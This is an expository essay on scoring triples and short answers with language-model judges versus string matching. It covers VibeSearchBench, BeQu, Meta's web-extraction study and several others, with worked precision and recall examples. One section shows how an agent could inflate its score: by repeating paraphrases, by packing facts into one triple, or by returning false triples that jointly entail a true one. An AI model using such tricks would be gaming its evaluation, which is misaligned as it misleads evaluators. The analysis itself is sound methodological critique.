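Under this rule, a judge could accept g4 from p3 alone by combining the hotel's name with the background fact that it is in Las Vegas. It could not accept g6 solely because it had learned in training that Kingdom Come: Deliverance II is an AA game. The rule is difficult to apply, however, when the judge has already learned the answer. A model that learned the venue of the 27th D.I.C.E. Awards in training can supply it without p3, so its verdict would be the same whether it used the predicted graph properly or ignored it.

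Other researchers ban outside knowledge. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a judge checks triples against the encyclopedia article from which a system produced them. It may accept paraphrases and direct inferences, but must reject a triple that can be supported only with knowledge from outside the article. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* has a similar ban. By contrast, the judge in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* is prompted to use background knowledge and to reject an answer only if it clearly contradicts the facts.

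A more lenient judge can produce a lower F1. Suppose the judge in the worked example uses its knowledge of Las Vegas to accept p3 as a direct match for g4, and therefore leaves p4 out of its list of supporting triples. Recall is still 4/6, but precision falls from 5/7 to 4/7, and F1 falls from 0.690 to 0.615. If the agent had never returned p4, accepting p3 would have raised F1, because precision and recall would both have been 4/6 instead of the 3/6 given by a strict judge.

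Outside knowledge would sometimes help, since answer keys contain mistakes. The calculus graph in *VibeSearchBench* gives 1671 as the publication year of Isaac Newton's *Method of Fluxions*. Newton finished the book in 1671, but it was not published until 1736. An agent that reports both dates correctly should fail to cover this triple, because nothing in its graph entails publication in 1671. A judge that knew the history might give credit anyway. That would be fairer to the agent, but the score would no longer measure agreement with the answer key.

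### What precision by support rewards

A true triple lowers precision if it supports none of the ground-truth triples. For example, p7 is true because Jan Valta is one of the game's two composers, but it supports none of the six ground-truth triples. Including it lowers precision from 5/6 to 5/7 and F1 from 0.741 to 0.690.

The penalty is reasonable in this case because the user never asks about music or cares about anything beyond the stated criteria, and the extraction prompt tells the agent to include only what the user asked for. Some of the tested models returned many unrequested triples. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, produced 42 triples with the relation "appellate_body_judge" in the benchmark's professional tasks, none of which supported anything in the answer keys. The benchmark's makers describe such triples as possibly accurate but not requested.

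False triples can also count as correct. Suppose an agent returns (DOOM: The Dark Ages, developed by, Warhorse Studios) and (DOOM: The Dark Ages, built with, CryEngine V). Both are false, because a different studio made that game with its own engine. But together they entail that Warhorse uses CryEngine V, which is true and is in the key as g3. The two triples therefore cover g3 and both count towards precision, because the four conditions do not require supporting triples to be true.

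Repetition can raise the score too. Suppose the agent adds three paraphrases of p1, such as (Warhorse Studios, created, KCD II). The predicted graph now has ten triples but no new information. If the judge names all four versions as support for g1, precision rises from 5/7 to 8/10 and F1 from 0.690 to 0.727. If it names only one, precision falls to 5/10 and F1 to 0.571. The definition refers to the predicted triples that contributed to the coverage, which could mean either. Two judges could agree on every ground-truth triple and still give the same graph very different scores. If the judge counts every paraphrase, an agent that keeps adding them could bring its precision close to 1 and its F1 close to 0.80 while still missing a third of the facts.

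An agent could also benefit from packing several facts into one triple. It could return a single triple with KCD II as the head, "summary" as the relation, and "AA game that Warhorse Studios built with CryEngine V; original Steam price $59.99; minimum GPU GTX 1060" as the tail. By subsumption, this would cover every ground-truth triple except the one about the award. Precision would be 1/1, recall 5/6, and F1 0.909, much higher than for the seven separate triples. The extraction prompt forbids this by requiring one fact per triple, but the formulas do not penalise violations.

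Researchers who study the order of events in news stories solved the problem of repetition for a simpler kind of graph. Their relations follow fixed rules. If A happened before B and B happened before C, then A happened before C. A program can add every relation that follows from the ones in a graph, which gives the graph's closure, or remove every relation that follows from the others, which gives its reduction. Ning, Feng and Roth (2019), in *A Structured Learning Approach to Temporal Relation Extraction*, scored their system with a measure called temporal awareness:

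precision = relations in the system's reduction that are also in the true graph's closure ÷ relations in the system's reduction

recall = relations in the true graph's reduction that are also in the system's closure ÷ relations in the true graph's reduction

In one of their examples, a story about a landslide, a system finds that the earth ripped houses from their foundations before the report that no one was hurt, and that this report came before firefighters said they would monitor the ground. A second system finds both relations and adds that the houses were ripped away before the firefighters' statement. The added relation follows from the other two, so the program removes it before calculating precision, and both systems get the same score. *Evaluating Temporal Graphs Built from Texts via Transitive Reduction* (2014) also leaves such relations out of precision because they are redundant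 by definition.

Closure can also add many relations to an answer key. In one dataset that Ning and colleagues used, annotators had labelled only 582 of 32,662 possible pairs of events. The fixed rules added 2,840 relations, almost five times as many. The other 89.5% of pairs remained unknown.

A language-model judge could imitate this by removing every predicted triple that follows from the rest before it calculates precision. That would bring the graph with three paraphrases back to seven triples and an F1 of 0.690. But this step would require many more judgements, and the result could depend on which of several equivalent triples the judge kept.

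Temporal awareness also checks precision in the opposite direction from *VibeSearchBench*, by testing whether the answer key entails the prediction rather than whether the prediction helps to entail something in the key. If an agent reports that the game costs under $60 and the key gives the price as $59.99, the temporal method would count the prediction as correct because the key entails it. *VibeSearchBench* would not, because the vaguer claim does not cover the exact price. The key makes p5 likely but not certain, so p5 might fail a strict test of whether the key entails it, but *VibeSearchBench* counts it because it helps to derive g3.

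### BeQu's single question

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Its benchmark, BeQu, tests what language models state when asked for everything they know about a subject, such as a building or a person. The model answers with a list of triples. Another language model extracts the reference triples from the subject's Wikipedia article and from search results.

For recall, the judge sees one reference triple and the full list of triples that the model produced for that subject. It answers one question: can the reference triple be inferred from the list? There are three possible answers:

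- the list entails the triple;
- the list contradicts it;
- the list does not determine whether it is true.

Recall is the share of reference triples that receive the first answer. This question covers all four of *VibeSearchBench*'s conditions, since a fact can be inferred from a paraphrase, a more detailed statement, a set of partial statements or a valid chain. The judge does not have to decide which condition applies, but it gets less guidance on borderline cases. The prompt does not mention chains or outside knowledge, though the judge must choose "undetermined" when the list alone is not enough to decide.

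The "contradicted" label does not affect the score, but it distinguishes mistakes from gaps. In an early run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference contradicted both claims. *VibeSearchBench* would count both as unsupported triples, with the same effect on precision as a true but irrelevant page number.

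The two benchmarks differ most in how they calculate precision. Giordano and Razniewski check each of the tested model's triples against passages from the reference texts instead of using supporting triples. A search program retrieves the ten most relevant passages, each up to 500 characters long, and the judge decides whether they entail the triple. A true statement can therefore count as correct even if it helps to cover none of the reference triples. If the passages confirmed every predicted triple in the worked example except p6, precision would be 6/7 instead of 5/7, and F1 would be 0.75. The composer would count in the agent's favour, but the two false triples about DOOM would not, because the passages would not support them.

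This suits BeQu, which is meant to measure how much a model knows and has no user with particular needs. It would suit a search benchmark less well, because an agent could raise its precision by adding true facts that nobody wanted. It also doesn't prevent repetition, since each of the three paraphrases of p1 would pass the check against the passages and precision would rise from 6/7 to 9/10.

BeQu also has a rule for conflicting evidence, which the four conditions lack. Its judge must answer "undetermined" if the list both supports and contradicts a reference triple. Suppose the agent in the worked example keeps p2, with its price of $59.99, and adds an eighth triple, (KCD II, Steam original price, $49.99). Under *VibeSearchBench*'s conditions, p2 still covers g2 and the wrong price counts only as one more unsupported triple, so F1 falls from 0.690 to 0.645. Under BeQu's rule, the agent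 also loses g2. Recall falls from 4/6 to 3/6, precision from 6/7 to 6/8, and F1 from 0.75 to 0.60.

Formal logic is closer to *VibeSearchBench* on this point. W3C requires that adding triples to a graph never cancels an inference the graph already supported. A contradictory graph formally entails every statement, although W3C cautions that nobody has to draw those conclusions. BeQu's rule prevents an agent from listing several possible prices and getting credit for the one that happens to be right, but an agent may also lose credit for honestly reporting that two reliable sources disagree.

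## Studies that score the same output by string match and by judge

The worked example above used an invented graph, so it can't show how much string matching and judging differ in practice. Several research groups have scored real outputs both ways. Some of these outputs are triples, but most are short answers to questions.

### Triples from web pages

In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content*, researchers at Meta tested how well language models turn web pages into triples. Annotators wrote out every triple on 180 pages from 60 websites, 4,741 triples in all. The pages contained tables and lists of attributes, without advertisements or menus. The annotators mostly kept each page's wording, which favours string matching because a model that also copies from the page will often produce the same strings.

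The researchers scored the models' triples in three ways. Exact matching ignored differences in case, spacing and punctuation. The other two methods scored pairs that a program had already matched by edit distance. The fuzzy score gave each pair partial credit for similar characters, while the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave full credit or none. The judge agreed with people on 95% of 150 sampled pairs.

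This table gives F1 scores, in percent, on 90 pages from unfamiliar kinds of website. "Fine-tuned" models had extra training on other annotated pages, and "examples" are sample pages, with their triples, included in the prompt. 70B and 3B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| System | Exact | Fuzzy | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three examples | 50.4 | 82.0 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 42.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 |
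| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 44.1 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 45.7 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 10.3 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 29.2 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no examples | 5.3 | 50.5 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, three examples | 12.4 | 36.6 | 27.8 |

The researchers also ran ten systems on pages from familiar websites. Across all 18 runs, F1 was 8.5 to 56.2 points higher with the judge than with exact matching. The gap was widest for models that had seen no examples and had to guess the annotators' wording. On the familiar websites, two examples from the same site raised Llama 3.1 70B's exact-match F1 from 10.1 to 79.6, but its judge-based F1 only from 61.0 to 90.2. Most of the exact-match gain therefore probably came from learning the annotators' conventions, not from finding more facts.

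Llama 3.1 70B was also the judge, and its runs without examples had the two largest gaps. Its judgments may have been biased towards its own wording. But both runs also had fuzzy scores above 63, and fuzzy scoring uses no language model, so this bias is unlikely to explain most of the gaps.

The fuzzy score was higher than the judge's in 16 of the 18 runs, because even triples with different meanings share some letters and earn partial credit. Fuzzy scoring helps weak systems most. On the unfamiliar websites, Llama 3.2 3B without examples gained 14.5 points from it, while GPT-4o gained 1.7.

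The scoring method also changes how the systems rank. The eight runs in the table form 28 pairs, and exact matching reverses the judge's order in six of them. For example, the fine-tuned 3B model beats the 70B model prompted without examples by 19 points under exact matching, but loses to it by 15 under the judge. Adding three examples to the 3B model's prompt more than doubles its exact-match score but lowers its judge-based score by 8 points.

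On the unfamiliar websites, fuzzy scoring reverses the order of only one of the 28 pairs of systems. On the familiar websites, it reverses one of 45 pairs, and exact matching reverses four. Under all three methods, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on the unfamiliar websites and GPT-4o came first on the familiar ones.

String similarity agreed less with the judge on complete web pages, which include menus and advertisements. For these pages, the researchers reported a cruder fuzzy score that compares the whole list of triples as one long string. Among five runs on unfamiliar websites, GPT-4o ranked first on judge-based F1, at 28.3, but fourth on the fuzzy score. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B ranked first on the fuzzy score and third under the judge. Comparing whole lists also penalises a system for listing its triples in a different order.

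The program uses edit distance to choose which pairs of triples the judge scores. If a model words a fact very differently from the answer key, the program may pair its triple with an unrelated one that shares more letters, so the judge never scores the right pair. Because the judge scores each pair separately, its results differ from exact matching mostly because of wording, which corresponds to direct match and perhaps some subsumption in *VibeSearchBench*.

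### Triples that people checked again

Researchers had found the same problem with exact matching before language-model judges became common. In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) asked crowd workers to re-examine outputs that exact matching had marked wrong. The outputs came from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and Flan-T5, a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned.

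| Dataset | Model | Rejected predictions that people accepted | Supposed misses that people excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (drugs and their side effects) | GPT-3 | 51.7% | 32.6% |
| CoNLL (people, places and organisations in news) | GPT-3 | 50.3% | 36.6% |
| NYT (24 relations in newspaper text) | Flan-T5 | 36.9% | 23.0% |

If half of a system's rejected triples are in fact correct, an exact-match precision of 0.60 should really be 0.80.

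Some of these errors were differences in wording. For a sentence about President Garfield's assassination, the reference has (Charles J. Guiteau, Kill, President James A. Garfield), while the model returned (James A. Garfield, Shot_By, Charles J. Guiteau). A judge that compares triples by meaning might accept the model's triple, though being shot does not entail being killed.

However, a judge with the same reference would not correct every error. In one NYT example, the model returned two places in Texas, Waco and Crawford, and the reference had only Waco. People counted Crawford as correct because they could read the sentence. A judge that saw only the reference triples should still reject it. In a CoNLL example, the reference itself was doubtful. It recorded that Vernon A. Walters lived in the United States, but the only evidence in the sentence was that he was a US ambassador. The percentages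 therefore reflect both the effects of strict matching, which a judge could correct, and omissions or mistakes in the reference, which it could not.

The crowd workers re-examined only apparent errors, so their corrections could raise a score but not lower it. Wadhwa and colleagues included the corrections in the large models' results, which gave GPT-3 an F1 of 76.5 on CoNLL, just above the 75.4 of REBEL, an older system trained for the task. Exact matching usually lowers such systems' scores less, because they learn the reference wording in training, but the one-point lead would be more convincing if people had re-examined REBEL's errors too.

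### Answers drawn from graphs

*Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) compared 12 ways of answering questions that require several facts. Some methods search a knowledge graph that a program has built from a collection of texts, while others search the texts directly or rely on the language model's memory. The study used 1,000 questions from each of three test collections and scored the final answers both by exact match and by a language-model judge.

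The judge's scores averaged about 10 points higher than the exact-match scores on HotpotQA, 4 on MuSiQue and less than 2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The increase varied widely between systems. On HotpotQA, one version of GraphRAG, a method that summarises clusters of related nodes, rose from 43% to 63%, while RAPTOR rose only from 68% to 70%. As a result, RAPTOR fell from joint first place under exact matching to sixth under the judge. On MuSiQue, IRCoT rose from eighth place to joint third. INSES, the paper's own system, came first or joint first on all three collections under both scoring methods.

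In five of the 36 comparisons, the judge's score was lower than the exact-match score. The largest gap was for a version of GraphRAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which scored 50% by exact match and 43% by judge. This is odd, because a judge should accept any answer that is identical to the reference. If both scores cover the same 1,000 answers, the judge must have rejected about 70 identical answers, or more if it also accepted some paraphrases. Alternatively, the exact-match program may have been looser than described and accepted longer answers that contained the reference.

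Gao and Metaxas observe that the two scores mostly rise and fall together, and they cite earlier research as evidence that judges are reliable. But a difference between the scores doesn't show whether exact matching was too strict or the judge was wrong. Someone has to label the answers by hand to find out which method is more accurate.

### Short answers with human labels

An appendix to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, describes a comparison in which three models answered 100 questions from each of four tests. A human annotator checked all 1,200 answers against the reference. The researchers prompted the models to finish with "the answer is X", and a program used a regex (a text search pattern) to find this phrase and compared X with the reference. Three language models also judged each answer, and the researchers averaged their verdicts.

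These are the percentages of answers counted as correct under each method on two of the tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

| Test | Model | Regex | Judges | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 66.3 | 66 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 32B | 59 | 73.7 | 73 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 59 | 61.0 | 59 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 92.3 | 92 |
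| GSM8K | Qwen 3 32B | 59 | 90.0 | 90 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 82 | 93.0 | 93 |

The judges agreed with the human annotator much more closely than the regex did. Their verdicts had a correlation of at least 0.967 (1 means perfect agreement) with the human labels for every model and test. The regex's correlation on GSM8K was between 0.34 and 0.59.

The regex also distorted the rankings. Three models on four tests give 12 pairwise comparisons. The regex reversed the human order in four, and the judges reversed none. Some reversals depend on very few answers. On MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, the regex put Gemma one question ahead of Qwen, while the human annotator put Qwen five points ahead. The regex also scored the two models equally on MMLU-Pro, where the human labels put Qwen 14 points ahead.

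Gemma benefited because it followed the requested format more closely. On three of the four tests, the regex agreed with the human annotator on all of Gemma's answers. On MMLU-Pro, the regex was slightly more accurate than the judges, which scored Gemma at 61% instead of 59%. A simple rule can work at least as well as a judge when a model's output follows the requested format.

Many of the regex's mistakes came from failing to find the final answer in a longer response. That problem matters less for triples, which already have separate fields. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured failures to find an answer separately from failures to match it, using 36 models and 15 tests. Its reference labels came from a language model, Nemotron-Super, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of a sample with 3,212 annotations.

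For questions about a given passage, the string method scored the extracted answer by the words it shared with the reference. This lowered measured accuracy by 12 to 31 points across the 13 models with detailed results. Gemma 3 27B lost 28.7 points, even though the program had almost no trouble finding its answers. The whole loss came from the comparison, often because the answers were wordier than the reference. This is closer to what happens when an agent writes a longer name than the one in a ground-truth triple.

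The scoring method also changed the models' rankings. Among the 36 models, Qwen 3 32B dropped by about 18 places on multiple-choice tests under string matching. On questions about passages, several models moved up or down by about seven places.

Using a language model is not enough to improve on string matching, because some models are poor judges. The following percentages show how often each method agreed with the reference labels on three tests:

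| Method | MMLU | CoQA (questions about passages) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 88.1 | 67.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 50.2 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 66.6 | 31.8 | 44.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.3 | 90.0 | 98.6 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 98.5 | 88.2 | 98.8 |

JudgeLM 33B, which was trained specifically to judge, and Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small general model, each did worse than string matching on 14 of the 15 tests. Gemma 3 12B did better on all 15. BERT-as-a-Judge, the classifier that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained on about a million labelled answers, has only 210 million parameters and takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. At least for short answers, it offers a middle option between string matching and a large judge, and it needs less computation than the large judge.

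The labels may favour the judges somewhat, since language models can make the same mistakes as the model that produced the labels. But people disagreed with that model on only 2.5% of the sample, far too little to explain a 23-point difference on CoQA unless the model's errors were concentrated there.

String-based rules can also be very accurate when correct answers have a standard form. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, used a rule-based program as the source of correct labels for difficult mathematics questions. The program recognises different ways of writing the same mathematical expression. The researchers measured how closely other methods agreed with it using Scott's π:

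π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Scott's π corrects for chance agreement. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18. With the reference answer, a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters reached a π of 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. For these questions, a well-designed rule and a judge with the reference give almost the same verdicts, so the choice between them hardly affects the score.

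No such program exists for answers in ordinary language, so the researchers graded those by hand. On 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond, recent judge models that were given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. The study compares these judges mainly with multiple-choice scoring, not string matching. Several models changed rank when the researchers switched from multiple choice to judged free answers, but the ranking stayed highly stable when they switched between three different judge models.

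Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without a list of options, which removed more than half of the original questions. A request to compare new video games has no single correct answer, and two good graphs could divide the same facts differently. So the near-human agreement on the remaining questions may not carry over to judging a graph with hundreds of triples.

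### The effect of the four coverage conditions

The results tables in *VibeSearchBench* give only judge-based scores. Without exact-match scores for the same graphs, the tables can't show how much the four conditions raise the scores or whether they change the models' ranking.

Exact matching would probably give very low scores on this benchmark. Its agents never see the answer key's wording, much like the models in the Meta study that extracted triples without examples, which had F1 scores of 0.6 to 10.3 by exact match and 36.0 to 66.5 by judge. The agents also have less text to copy from, because they gather facts from many websites instead of from a single page that the annotators also used.

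However, comparing the full coverage rule only with exact matching would combine the effect of tolerating different wording with the effect of crediting facts spread over several triples. Researchers could separate these effects by scoring the same predicted graphs with exact matching, a pairwise judge and the full coverage rule. The difference between the last two scores would come mainly from collective coverage and compositional derivation.

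For recall, researchers could already get a rough upper limit on how many facts needed several triples by counting the covered facts for which the judge listed at least two supporting triples. The true number would be lower, because the judge may also list two paraphrases that each cover a fact alone. Counting separately for each model would show whether some models gain more than others, as one would expect if some split their facts into smaller pieces.

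## Human checks of the judges, and how judge errors change a score

A judge that gives higher scores than string matching is an improvement only if the extra facts it accepts are in the predicted graph. Researchers check this by having people label a sample of the triples the judge scored and counting how often the judge agrees with them. For triples and graphs, published agreement rates range from below 30% to about 99%, partly because researchers count agreement in different ways.

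### An expert review of 50 search runs

The makers of *VibeSearchBench* picked 50 trajectories at random for experts to review. A trajectory is the full record of one agent's attempt at one task. They compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of three judges, all of them models from Chinese companies:

| Judge | Agreement on covered triples | Agreement on uncovered triples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
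| Qwen3.5 | 99.36% | 98.16% | 98.76% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.64% | 99.20% | 98.92% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 98.00% | 99.12% | 98.56% |

Each overall figure is the mean of the two figures beside it. This equals the share of matching verdicts only if the sample had as many covered triples as uncovered ones. Agents on this benchmark typically cover between a fifth and two fifths of the ground-truth triples, so most triples in the sample were probably uncovered unless the researchers balanced it. If 30% were covered, the share of matching verdicts would be 98.5% for Qwen, 99.0% for Kimi and 98.8% for Seed, which would put Seed ahead of Qwen.

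With an average of 298 ground-truth triples per task, 50 trajectories contain about 15,000 triples, so chance errors on single triples matter little. But errors within a trajectory can share a cause. For example, a judge that reads one relation too loosely may make the same mistake on 20 triples in a row. The sample also has only about seven trajectories for each of the seven tested models, too few to show whether a judge is more lenient with some models than others.

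The researchers do not report whether the experts labelled the triples before seeing the judges' verdicts. At 30 seconds per triple, labelling 15,000 from scratch would take about 125 hours. Checking a judge's verdicts is much faster, but people tend to accept a verdict that looks reasonable, and few would search hundreds of predicted triples for a chain the judge might have missed. If the experts worked this way, the agreement rates are probably too high. The researchers also do not report how often the experts agreed with each other, so some of the 1% disagreement could be the experts' own mistakes.

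The review covered only recall. Precision depends on which supporting triples the judge names, and nobody compared those lists with an expert's. This gap is serious because, in the earlier example with three added paraphrases, F1 ranged from 0.571 to 0.727 depending only on which supporting triples the judge named.

The figures also combine all four kinds of coverage, so they don't show the miss rate for each kind. Qwen missed only 0.64% of the covered triples, but all of those misses could have been triples that needed a chain. If 5% of the covered triples needed one, Qwen missed at most 13% of them. If only 1% did, it could have missed almost two thirds. The researchers also do not say which judge produced the benchmark's main scores, so it is unclear which row of the table applies to those scores.

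### A weaker result from BeQu

Giordano and Razniewski tried seven open models as judges for BeQu and chose Google's Gemma 4 26B. People labelled 100 triples for precision and 100 for recall as entailed, contradicted or undetermined. Gemma gave the same label in 83% of cases, more than any other candidate. With only 200 triples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 88%. Choosing the best of several judges on one small sample also tends to overstate the winner's agreement with people slightly.

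Some of the disagreements don't affect the score, because only the label "entailed" earns credit. For example, the score is the same if the judge's label is "undetermined" and the person's is "contradicted". Agreement on whether the label should be "entailed" is therefore at least 83%.

Gemma's verdicts also had an average kappa of 0.721 with those of the other six models. Kappa corrects for chance agreement with the same formula as Scott's π. The usual version, Cohen's kappa, differs from π only in estimating chance agreement from each judge's own label frequencies instead of pooling the two judges' labels. The correction matters most when one label is very common. In BeQu's main experiment, Gemma labelled 75% of the recall triples undetermined, 19% entailed and 6% contradicted. Two judges who assigned labels at random in these proportions would still agree on 60% of the triples (0.75² +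 0.19² + 0.06²). For precision, where 44% were undetermined, 49% entailed and 7% contradicted, they would agree on 44%.

These two chance rates average 52%. If the test sample had a similar mix of labels, a kappa of 0.721 means that Gemma and another model gave the same label about 87% of the time. Gemma's 83% agreement with people would be a kappa of about 0.65. So Gemma seems to have agreed with other language models slightly more than with people.

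Giordano and Razniewski also analysed the 131,636 verdicts in the main experiment that were not "entailed". In 7% of the undetermined recall verdicts, the judge's stated reason was that the list did not give the fact explicitly. One case concerned the Ramal de Braga, a railway in Portugal. The tested model described it as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length. The judge refused credit for the reference triple (Ramal de Braga, type, branch line) because no triple in the list identified it as a branch line.

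Giordano and Razniewski count this as excessive strictness, but that is debatable, because a railway line need not be a branch line. The best clue is the name, since "ramal" is Portuguese for a branch. Careful people could disagree about whether a judge may use its knowledge of Portuguese.

The judge's strictness could lower scores considerably. The 7% amounts to about 5% of all reference triples. If all of these deserved credit, average recall across the 20 tested models would be about 24% instead of 19%, and the judge would have credited only about 79% of the reference facts present in the answers. The effect is probably smaller, because "not explicitly stated" is sometimes a good reason to reject a triple.

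In scoring precision, the judge sometimes seems too strict because of what the search program retrieves. One model stated that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata. The retrieved passages mentioned only Kolkata, so the judge was right to call the triple undetermined, even if another passage in the reference texts named Rajarhat. Retrieving more passages might fix this, but a better judge would not.

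Changing the judge can change the scores a lot. In June 2026, Giordano and Razniewski ran two experiments with Llama 4 Scout as the judge instead of Gemma, which judged their main experiment. They warn that the Llama scores are not comparable with the later ones. In one of the Llama experiments, which split the subjects into three groups by popularity, recall in every group was at least 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and at least 0.35 for DeepSeek V3.2. In the main experiment, recall was 0.26 for GPT-5.4 and 0.25 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek matched or beat GPT-5.4 in all three groups but was slightly behind it in the main experiment. The sampling also changed, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

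### Why one check found 99% and the other 83%

The gap between the two checks is weak evidence about the judges themselves because the checks differ in so many ways. BeQu uses three labels, which leaves more room for disagreement than the two in *VibeSearchBench*. Half of BeQu's sample also came from a different task, checking a model's triple against ten passages of text.

The judges differ in size and instructions. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time, while Gemma has 26 billion and uses about 4 billion. The *VibeSearchBench* prompt includes detailed criteria and worked examples, which can settle borderline cases in advance, while BeQu's prompt asks a single question.

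The material being judged may matter more. Experts wrote and reviewed the ground-truth triples for *VibeSearchBench*, whereas a language model extracted BeQu's reference triples. Many of BeQu's triples have vague relations such as "type" and "is a", so it is often unclear what would count as covering them. A large search task also has many easy verdicts. If an agent never found a particular game, the judge can safely reject every triple about that game's price, graphics card and studio.

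The annotation method could also explain much of the gap, if the experts in one study corrected existing verdicts and the annotators in the other labeled from scratch. Running Gemma on the 50 trajectories would show how much of the gap comes from the judge, and new labels from experts who had not seen any verdicts would show how much comes from the annotation.

The judge in Meta's study of web pages agreed with people 95% of the time, but its task was easier than that of either of the other two judges because it was given only two triples at a time.

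### A judge that has to count

The lowest agreement rates come from a study in which the judge also did the counting. In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges on relations that other models had extracted from medical texts, such as which drug causes which side effect. The judge saw the text, the correct relations and the model's answer. It returned the number of relations in the answer and the number of those that were correct. The researchers counted a verdict as right only if both numbers matched a human annotator's.

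On answers from four older models, the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, matched the human counts for 48% to 59% of answers, depending on the dataset. The other seven judges matched fewer than 50% on all three datasets. The researchers suspected that free-text answers were hard to count, so they had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions twice, once in free text and once as a structured list. With the list, the best judge's agreement with the human counts rose from 48% to 70% on side effects, from 47% to 54% on interactions between drugs, and from 66% to 72% on drug targets.

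One example shows how judging free text went wrong. A model listed two chemicals with six side effects each, making 12 relations, eight of them correct. The judge, GPT-4o mini, counted only six relations, five of them correct. This error raised precision from 8/12 (67%) to 5/6 (83%). It also lowered recall from 100% to 5/8 (63%), since the answer key had eight relations. In another answer, the judge apparently treated "Thiopentone and propofol" as a single drug.

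Agreement on whole answers is a much stricter measure than agreement on single triples. A judge that is right about each triple 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six triples in an answer right only 74% of the time. Whole-answer agreement can also overstate a judge's accuracy, because accepting one wrong triple and rejecting one correct one still gives the right total.

*VibeSearchBench* avoids the counting problem because the agents already answer in separate triples and the judge gives a verdict on each ground-truth triple. All eight judges in the medical study were also small or inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025, so its percentages should not be used to predict how well a current model would judge.

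Training helped the small judges. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 human verdicts about side effects and then tested it on drug targets. Its agreement with people rose from 62% to 76%, higher than that of any untrained judge. A benchmark maker with a few hundred expert labels could therefore use some of them to train a small judge and the rest to test it.

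### Checking how a judge follows chains

*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which scores support from 0 to 5, tested chains of triples directly. The researchers read the written reasoning of their judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, for 50 target triples and found no case where it used facts from outside the supplied triples. The targets were facts that the tested models had retained, and o4-mini had probably learned many of them too, so it could have used that knowledge instead.

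Finding no violations in 50 cases does not rule them out. If the true rate were 6%, a sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in 20. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because the model can reach its verdict from memory and then write a justification for it.

The researchers next removed triples at random to vary the strength of the support. The judge scored each case three times, and three PhD students scored the same cases under the same instructions. The judge's average scores correlated strongly with the students'. However, correlation doesn't reveal a constant bias. A judge that scored every case one point higher than the students would correlate perfectly with them, but if a score of 3 counted as covered, it would accept many more triples than they would.

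In the large disagreements where the students gave the higher score, the judge had usually overlooked a step in a chain. Where the judge scored higher, the set often had 50 to 100 triples with several relations between the same things, and the students had missed a valid path despite having a diagram. The predicted graphs in *VibeSearchBench* can be several times larger. Human labels for chains in graphs of that size are not necessarily more accurate than the judge's, so a disagreement should lead to a second look at both.

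### How errors change the observed recall

The error in a score depends on the judge's sensitivity (the share of truly covered triples that it labels covered), its specificity (the share of truly uncovered triples that it labels uncovered), and how many triples are truly covered. An agreement rate does not directly show the size of this error.

Suppose a ground-truth graph has N triples and the true recall is r. Then r × N triples are truly covered, and the judge correctly accepts a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − r) × N are uncovered, and the judge wrongly accepts a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives:

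observed recall = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

This table applies the formula to five judges. The true recall is assumed in every row. The error rates for the first three judges are those published in *VibeSearchBench*, and the rates for the last two are also assumed.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | True recall | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.9936 | 0.9816 | 0.30 | 0.311 |
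| Kimi K2.6 | 0.9864 | 0.9920 | 0.30 | 0.302 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 0.9800 | 0.9912 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Judge with 83% in both classes (assumed) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.335 |
| Strict judge (assumed) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.254 |

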